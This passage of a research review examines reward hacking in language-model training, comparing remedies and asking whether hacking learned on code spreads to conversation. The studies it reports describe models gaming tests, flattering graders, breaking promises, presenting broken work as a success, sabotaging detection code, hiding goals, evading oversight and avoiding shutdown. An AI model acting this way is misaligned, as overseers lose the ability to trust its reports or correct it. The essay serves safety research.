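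Reinforcement learning is a harder test of inoculation because the model discovers the hack itself. In the December 2025 coding experiment, inoculation gave only modest protection. Some models rarely hacked once the instruction was removed, while others hacked almost every time. The instruction that protected best also reduced coding performance the most.

Inoculation may be better at limiting wider harm. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that models which learned to hack also became more misaligned in general, but models trained with inoculation prompts scored about the same as models that had never hacked. Training a model on documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour did not protect it from the wider misalignment, even though the model adopted this belief and defended it in debate.

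None of these experiments covers a chat model that discovers flattery during reinforcement learning. Even if inoculation worked in that case, the model would learn to flatter on request instead of learning to give better advice. A user who asked for an encouraging opinion might then trigger the flattery again.

### Staying close to the starting model

A KL penalty requires no knowledge of the hack. The policy is trained to maximise

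reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The method assumes that the starting model behaves acceptably and that hacking requires a large departure from it.

The penalty has worked poorly on both kinds of task. In the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, it made training settle earlier but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. They compare its effect to stopping early, and warn that the result may depend on their training settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on general instructions with four penalty weights (β) from 0.001 to 0.1, and all four policies hacked the judge about as much as a policy with no penalty. On *Countdown-Code*, *Right in the Right Way* tested β at 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and the hacking rate stayed above 96% each time.

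A short calculation suggests that a KL penalty is weakest against habits the starting model already has, which often include flattery. If the starting policy hacks in a share p of its responses, it can move to hacking every time at a KL divergence of only log(1/p). For p = 10%, that is 2.3 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.023 points when the penalty coefficient β is 0.01, while a successful hack typically adds a full point to the reward. If half of a chat model's replies already contain flattery, the penalty for flattering every time falls to 0.007 points.

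*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without fixing the reward. The paper also notes that some recent large-scale training on reasoning tasks has dropped the penalty.

A newer method lets the policy move further but steers it away from unstable solutions. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that hacks often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change to a response makes a large difference to its reward. An odd piece of formatting that happens to confuse a judge is an example. They subtract a penalty based on the gradient, which measures how quickly the expected reward changes as the model's weights change:

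expected reward − γ × (size of gradient)²

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers tested the method with a reward model, and on mathematics with rule-based rewards and an LLM judge. It beat a KL penalty in all three settings. With the reward model, a GPT judge preferred its outputs more often. With rule-based rewards, it kept the policy from focusing on the answer's format, and with the LLM judge it prevented hacking.

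This is one of the few remedies that researchers have tried on both kinds of task, although the open-ended result again depends on an LLM's judgment. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only sharp peaks. A judge that rewards praise probably rewards it in many wordings, so flattery may be a plateau rather than a peak, and the method might not discourage it.

### Averaging or varying the reward

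An older remedy for open-ended tasks is to train several reward models and combine their scores, or average their weights into a single model, so that errors that differ between the models partly cancel. Yang and colleagues cite several examples, including a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, whose title says that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Averaging can't remove a bias toward praise that all the models share, just as adding raters can't remove one that all the raters share. It also requires training and running extra models.

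Rubric Dropout, a method from Yang and colleagues, gets some of the same variety from a single judge. At each training step, it drops a random share of the rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three. The judge scores all responses to a prompt on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies "well organised" adds nothing to the score on steps that omit that criterion.

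The researchers explain the idea in terms of noise. If a share f of the criteria is dropped, a criterion on which a response beats its group's average by a points adds f(1 − f)a² to the variance of the response's total lead. Suppose one response leads by 6 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of six. With f = 0.5, both keep an average lead of 3 points, but the variance is 9 for the first and 1.5 for the second. The training signal is therefore less reliable for a response that depends on one trick. The researchers offer this as intuition and haven't shown that it is the mechanism.

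They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, with Claude as the gold judge. These are the average gold scores of the 8-billion-parameter model late in training:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |
| About 60% | 27.7% | Not tested |

The recommended dropout rate is 30 to 50% of the criteria. Dropout slowed the decline in gold score but didn't prevent it. On science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peaks were similar with and without dropout, so a developer who could afford a gold judge could get much of the benefit by stopping training when the gold score peaks.

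The 2-point medical gain in the table is also smaller than the difference between two runs of the same set-up. Most set-ups had only one run, but the 4-billion-parameter model had two medical runs with half the criteria dropped, and their gold scores were 23.1% and 26.2%. The 7-point gain on science is more convincing, but no human raters checked either result, and Claude may share a bias with the training judge.

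The nearest equivalent for code would be to run a random selection of tests at each step. This might discourage tricks that pass only a few tests, but it wouldn't stop a model from editing the test file, because its code would pass any selection of the edited tests.

### Rewarding resemblance to good examples

The method in *Right in the Right Way*, called VARL, adds information that the original reward lacks. A second model, the discriminator, learns to distinguish example responses from the policy's own. The reward is

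(1 if the response passes the check, otherwise 0) × (discriminator's probability that it is an example)

The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy, so it can adapt to changes in the policy's behavior. If a feature appears in a share h of the examples and a share m of the policy's responses, the ideal discriminator scores it h/(h + m). In the *Countdown-Code* experiment, 10% of the examples were hacks. If the policy began to hack 90% of the time, a hack would score 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1, while an honest solution would score 0.9.

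The results fit this account. Hacking rose briefly around step 30, then fell to 1% by the end of training. The share of puzzles the model really solved rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as for a model trained on the secure check. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the examples, so this part of the study didn't use human demonstrations.

The researchers also used VARL to train a model to write stories, with 25,000 human stories from Reddit as examples. Instead of a program check, an LLM judge compared each new story with a human one. GPT-5.5, which was not used in training, preferred the model's story to the human one 22% of the time, up from 2%. Ordinary training against the judge did slightly better on this measure but narrowed the model's style. More than half of the stories it produced had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories, and about 30% were overwritten. VARL's stories stayed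 much closer to the human stories' mix of styles.

The same method nearly eliminated an obvious hack in code and reduced a stylistic one in fiction. The fiction result is weaker because the only measure of overall quality slightly favoured ordinary training. Fiction also took more preparation because, when the discriminator read whole stories, it relied on their length and training became unstable. The researchers gave it short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead.

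For advice tasks, the method would need good examples of candid replies. If half the examples flattered the user, the discriminator would discourage flattery only while the policy flattered in more than half of its replies.

### Steering the finished model

Meek and colleagues change the model's internal activity as it writes, rather than its training. They either push that activity away from the hacking direction they found in the model's coding records or limit how far it can move along that direction.

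On coding tasks with impossible tests, Qwen3.5-27B hacked 27% of the time without steering. The stronger steering settings cut this to between 0 and 3%, mostly with little effect on how many ordinary problems the model solved. Steering away from the same direction also reduced hacking on natural-language tasks from School of Reward Hacks, but only from 42% to 28%. A version tailored to those tasks cut it to 6%, but the share of degenerate answers rose from 4% to 11%.

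The transfer was therefore partial, and the researchers needed 91 of the 400 natural-language examples to choose new settings. They studied only one model and used an LLM judge to label the hacks. A list of principles in the prompt cut hacking on code to 2%, about as well as steering did, but most of that benefit disappeared when they added a sentence telling the model to disregard any rule that stopped it from passing the tests.

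### Does a remedy need to know the hack?

The evidence is mixed on whether remedies carry over better when they don't need a description of the hack. Such remedies could be used on open-ended tasks without first defining flattery, for example. Gradient regularisation and VARL are of this kind, and both had some success on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The KL penalty also needs no description, but it fails on both. Steering does need labelled hacks, yet a direction found in code still removed a third of the hacking on language tasks.

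Whether a remedy requires knowing the hack in advance seems to be a better guide to how much work it takes to transfer than to whether it will succeed. Monitors, inoculation prompts and steering need new descriptions, labels or settings for a new kind of task, whereas a developer can apply a KL penalty or gradient regularisation almost unchanged. This pattern is tentative because so few remedies have been tested on both kinds of task.

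| Remedy | Procedure | What it presupposes | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the check | Add tests, strengthen the judge or revise the rubric | A way to recognise bad answers, though not always the exact hack | Works well when a better program exists | Better rubrics, but only indirect evidence of less hacking |
| Penalising or discarding | Act on responses that a monitor flags | A monitor that can recognise the hack | Penalties usually work, even with weak monitors | Doubtful where people disagree about the hack |
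| Inoculation prompting | Allow the hack in training, then remove the permission | A rough description of the hack | Helps in fine-tuning, unreliable in reinforcement learning | Tested on flattery in fine-tuning only |
| KL penalty | Charge the policy for moving away from its starting model | A starting model without the bad habit | Hacking stayed above 96% | No lasting benefit in 2022 or 2026 |
| Gradient regularisation | Discourage solutions where reward changes sharply | Hacks that sit on sharp peaks | Reduced hacking of rules and a judge | Better results according to a GPT judge |
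| Averaging reward models | Combine several models' scores or weights | Models with different errors | Little use where an exact check exists | Reduces hacking but doesn't eliminate it |
| Rubric Dropout | Ignore random criteria at each step | A rubric with many criteria | Untested | Slows the decline, according to a stronger judge |
| VARL | Reward resemblance to examples as well as passing | Good examples and a usable check | Hacking fell to 1% | More varied stories, with no gain in win rate over ordinary training |
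| Steering | Push activations away from a hacking direction | Labelled hacks and access to the model's activations | Hacking fell from 27% to 0–3% | Fell from 42% to 28%, or to 6% with tailoring |

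## Does a habit of hacking spread from code to conversation?

Whether hacking spreads from code to conversation is a question about one trained model's behaviour, which is separate from whether research findings hold on both kinds of task. It still matters because special-casing in code is much easier to measure than flattery in conversation. If both come from one underlying disposition, a model's cheating rate on code is evidence about how it behaves in conversation, but if they are separate habits, it is weak evidence at best.

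Tricks such as replacing a test file have no use in conversation. Hacking can spread there only if training on code teaches something more general, such as a tendency to work out what the grader rewards or a willingness to cut corners.

### Training on small hacks

In 2024, researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on four sets of multiple-choice questions with flawed scoring, which rewarded sycophancy and similar faults. The model wrote private notes before each answer. In each of 15 rounds, it answered every question five times, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answers. After training, the model hacked 2.6 times as often on four other sets of questions.

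The increase varied a lot between tasks. It was 1 percentage point on a task in which an email assistant could hide a complaint about its own conduct, and 19 points on a coding task in which the model had to choose between a good program that failed one faulty test and a list of if-statements that passed every test. The model's notes also contained more reasoning about what its conversation partner believed and how its answer would be scored.

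School of Reward Hacks, the 2025 dataset behind some of the probe and steering experiments, produced a similar result with newer models. It contains more than a thousand examples of hacks on small, harmless tasks, such as writing a thank-you note that earns points for every word like "grateful". After being fine-tuned on these examples, GPT-4.1 and three smaller models also hacked in new settings, for example by choosing graders who knew less about the subject. GPT-4.1 also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as trying to avoid being shut down.

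*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* measures how much training on minor hacks increases serious ones. Its dataset has 8,993 tasks written by language models. After fine-tuning on hacks that did only minor harm, GPT-4.1 hacked 78% of the time on tasks where hacking meant causing significant harm, up from 28%. Fine-tuning only on tasks without oversight also increased how often the model evaded oversight in order to hack, from 23% to 50%.

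These results show that hacking can spread between tasks that look different. But the 2024 study mostly shows hacking spreading to code, from training that included sycophancy. The fine-tuning experiments also used a wide variety of hacks. When the examples have only gaming the score in common, that is the easiest thing for a model to learn from them. Reinforcement learning on code may produce a much narrower habit, because a policy often settles on one trick that works across all its training tasks.

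### Hacking learned in coding environments

The best-known case of hacking in code leading to wider misbehaviour comes from *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They taught a model about possible hacks, through documents or instructions, and then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used for its production models. Once the model had learned to hack, it did worse on tests of other misbehaviour. When the researchers had it work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to hide them.

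The researchers then gave the model safety training on ordinary chat prompts. It behaved well in chat-like tests afterwards, but the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent on harder tasks. (Inoculation prompting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour.)

So behavior learned in code did spread to conversation, and chat training then removed it only from conversation. Commercial chat models get a lot of chat training, so testing them only in casual chats could miss this kind of spread. But sabotage and concealed goals differ from flattery and padding, and a model can become more hostile in general without getting better at pleasing a judge of business plans.

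In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) came closer to testing whether hacking itself spreads. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on coding environments with loopholes. The model's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38% on short programming problems from *ImpossibleBench*, but only slightly on the single-turn text tasks in *School of Reward Hacks*.

This is the most direct evidence against spread from code to text, but it has two weaknesses. The model already hacked the text tasks often before the training, so there was less room for an increase. Hacking also rose only slightly on the *ImpossibleBench* tasks that involve larger software projects, so the training may have taught a habit too narrow to spread to other kinds of code, let alone conversation.

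The researchers also trained versions of the model to follow a written constitution, whose rules included being honest and never gaming an evaluation. After the same coding training, these versions also hacked on code, but on School of Reward Hacks they hacked about half as often as the ordinary model. A model can apparently keep much of its good behaviour on text tasks while it learns to cheat on code.

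Good behaviour didn't spread well from conversation to code either. Khursheed and colleagues devoted about a quarter of each training step to questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a metric, and a judge rewarded answers that followed the rules. The models hacked just as much on code as without these questions. This fits Anthropic's finding that chat-style safety training fixed only chat-like behaviour.

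Another experiment in the same study shows that a learned habit can depend closely on the form of a task. The researchers rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests only when the requests were rewritten as mathematics problems. The rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. It rose somewhat for requests rewritten as code, and barely at all for requests rewritten as story scenes. This narrowness was partly deliberate, because the training penalised harmful answers to requests that had not been rewritten. All of these experiments used one family of models at one size.

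How far hacking spreads depends a great deal on the model. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of coding exploit and then tested them on 13 other types. GPT-OSS 20B and the larger Qwen 3 32B had learned to find hacks about equally well, each finding about 35% of the new exploits when the prompt told them to look for hacks. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still used about 25% of them, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%, so only GPT-OSS had become much more inclined to use them.

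Qwen models can generalise hacking. In *Countdown-Code*, an older Qwen model carried its hacking from the number puzzle to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The training method may matter as much as the model family. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* used four environments with different loopholes and found that exploits transferred "in structured but limited ways". In several cases, exploits learned by reinforcement learning were harder to remove than the same exploits copied from another model's outputs.

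### Measuring reward-seeking

The most worrying thing code training could teach a model is a general disposition to please the grader, because this could affect any task the model believes someone is grading. Researchers call this disposition reward-seeking, which means doing what the model believes its grader rewards, even when that goes against what users or developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked an OpenAI model, late in its training, for a random odd number. The prompt also contained stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

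Written reasoning isn't a reliable measure, because a model may act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented articles, papers and textbooks that treated a chosen claim as true, then measured how its behaviour changed.

One set of beliefs isn't enough. Suppose the articles describe graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python. If the model then writes more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have inferred that users like them, or simply have read about them more often. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained two copies of the model on opposite facts:

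- In one copy's articles, the grader rewards list comprehensions and another authority wants ordinary loops.
- In the other copy's articles, the grader rewards ordinary loops and the other authority wants list comprehensions.

The other authority could be the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU regulation. Both copies read about both styles, so only the preferences differ. The measure is

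grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards them) − (rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards loops)

If the copies use comprehensions 70% and 20% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is zero if a model ignores both the grader and the other authority, and negative if it follows the other authority.

The researchers checked the method on models whose disposition they partly knew. The average gap was 86 points for a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this model had picked up the habit less strongly. The researchers also trained three models to defer to the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the method identified the right authority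 each time.

They then applied the method to several stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. Gaps between other authorities stayed comparatively flat and close to zero, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to anything it read in the articles.

The same trend appeared when honesty was at stake. In one test the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish its coding task without it. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the rates at which it broke the promise:

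| Stage of o3 training | Articles describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Articles describe a grader that rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version of the model kept its promise more often than the earlier one when honesty appeared to earn reward. An ordinary honesty test might therefore have shown an improvement, even though the model's honesty depended much more than before on whether the grader appeared to reward it.

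This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase a disposition that isn't tied to one trick. It is weaker evidence about conversation, because Højmark and colleagues report results for coding style and honesty at work but none for flattery. Their method could test flattery with little change. One copy of a model would read that graders reward praise and users want candour, and another would read the reverse. Both would then give opinions on business plans. If the model had been trained mostly on code, a large gap between the two copies' opinions would be strong evidence that the habit spreads to conversation.

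They also point out that hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model that always skips difficult tests may be following a reflex learned in training, without reasoning about rewards. Such a reflex has no obvious use in chat. But a reward-seeker can behave well as long as it believes good behaviour scores best.

At least some cheating by current models is based on beliefs about how their work will be judged, rather than just habit. *Why do models task game* tested DeepSeek v4 Pro on realistic coding tasks and found that its cheating depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. In one task, it had to speed up a web dashboard without changing how the charts looked. It noticed that the automatic checks didn't cover appearance, submitted a faster version with the wrong colours, and presented it as a success. This happened in only two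 of 77 attempts, but it shows that a model can knowingly exploit a gap in the checks.

The same post reports that, across many models, those that cheated more as coding agents also made up more answers to impossible questions in ordinary chat, such as how to convert a time with a command-line tool that doesn't exist. The post calls this weak evidence of a general propensity. The correlation could also come from the models' developers, since a company that works hard to prevent cheating on code may work equally hard to prevent made-up answers.

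### Real gains spread unevenly

If improvements from training on one kind of task carry over to the other, one might expect hacks to carry over too. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the improvements in a controlled experiment in *Where and What to Reward*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model without chat training, on 5,000 prompts at a time, and varied only the prompts and the source of the reward.

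The table gives some of their results. MATH500 and AIME are sets of math problems, HumanEval tests programming, and AlpacaEval has a language model compare replies to open-ended requests. The last two columns show results from different judges, Qwen2-72B and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval, Qwen judge | AlpacaEval, Gemini judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | Not reported |
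| Mathematics with an answer checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 8.9 |
| Questions from many subjects with a model that checks answers | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 11.4 |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 21.9 |

Training on chat improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, except on the hardest problems. Training on mathematics also improved chat considerably, but much less than training on chat did. More checkable data didn't seem to help. Another group trained a model on 46 times as many questions with the same kind of verifier, and it scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

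Some of the advantage of chat training could itself be reward hacking. The policy trained against a reward model with no KL penalty, its replies became longer, and only language models judged them. But the advantage remained with a different judge and on another benchmark that corrected for length and formatting, where the chat-trained model scored 77.0 and the mathematics-trained model scored 62.8. The advantage is probably real, although its size is uncertain.

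There are good reasons why gains and hacks might spread differently. Better reasoning helps with nearly any task, and nearly any grader rewards it. On MATH500, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to 20.0% after chat training, so the model had improved at something that both kinds of task require. A hack carries over only to graders with the same weakness. For example, returning stored answers doesn't raise the score of a business plan, and praise has no effect on an answer checker.

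Hacking could also spread the other way, from conversation to code. A reward model trained on human preferences may reward flattery, which an answer checker does not. The training that most improves open-ended writing is therefore also the most likely to teach flattery directly, whether or not any habit spreads from code. This is a guess, because Yin and colleagues measured gains, not hacking. Running a flattery test and a coding benchmark such as *ImpossibleBench* on their trained models would be an easy way to check it.

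### What falling cheating rates mean for chat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on leading models. It includes a reward hacking benchmark with 25 scenarios, in which agents carry out ordinary tasks and have a chance to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%.

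Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% for Claude Opus 5. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The benchmark also covers behavior other than tampering with scores. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was using.

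These figures suggest newer models cheat less, but they only compare models on one benchmark rather than track a trend over time. Gemini 3.8 Flash may differ from the Gemini 4 models in size and purpose as well as age. The estimates are also rough because there are so few scenarios, and the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Results for slightly older models from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) don't show the same decline. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each. Gray Swan used different tasks and a different definition of cheating, so its results and AISI's can't be plotted as one curve.

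The measured rate of cheating also depends on how thorough the audit is. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 records of 22 models working on a set of cybersecurity problems and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. Earlier audits had found it in 0.3% of one set of records and 3.4% of successful runs in another.

He then tried to stop the cheating with instructions. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, and the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Models searched the web for solutions less, but the cheating shifted towards probing the system that ran the test. So even within one set of tasks, a large overall fall in cheating can hide growth in a different hack. In four models, instructions against cheating increased it.

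Whether falling rates on agent tasks indicate better behaviour in conversation depends on how developers achieved them. Training that weakened a general disposition to please the grader should reduce flattery too. Penalties for tampering with tests and crossing known boundaries might not reduce flattery, much as chat training didn't reduce agents' misbehaviour in the Anthropic experiment. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so models can't have memorised them, but developers can still train on similar ones.

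Reward-seeking makes low rates of cheating even harder to interpret. A model that has learned that graders now punish cheating will cheat less wherever it expects a grader to notice. The late o3 version behaved this way when it broke its promise only 9% of the time. The same model would not have this reason to avoid overpraising a business plan, because a grader is unlikely to notice slightly too much praise.

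Greenblatt reported the most overselling on work that a program can't easily check. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that cheating could mislead users "when completing tasks where success is hard to verify". A benchmark that can reliably detect cheating will tend to leave out such tasks.

Gray Swan's tracker could provide some evidence on the link, because it has separate benchmarks for reward hacking and sycophancy. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 18.6% on the first and 17.0% on the second. One model isn't enough to establish a relationship, but the full set could show whether models that cheat less on agent tasks also flatter less. Comparing successive models from the same company would be more informative than comparing companies, since it would partly control for differences in developers' priorities. If cheating fell sharply between versions and sycophancy didn't change, a low cheating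 rate would be a poor reason to trust a model's opinion of a business plan.
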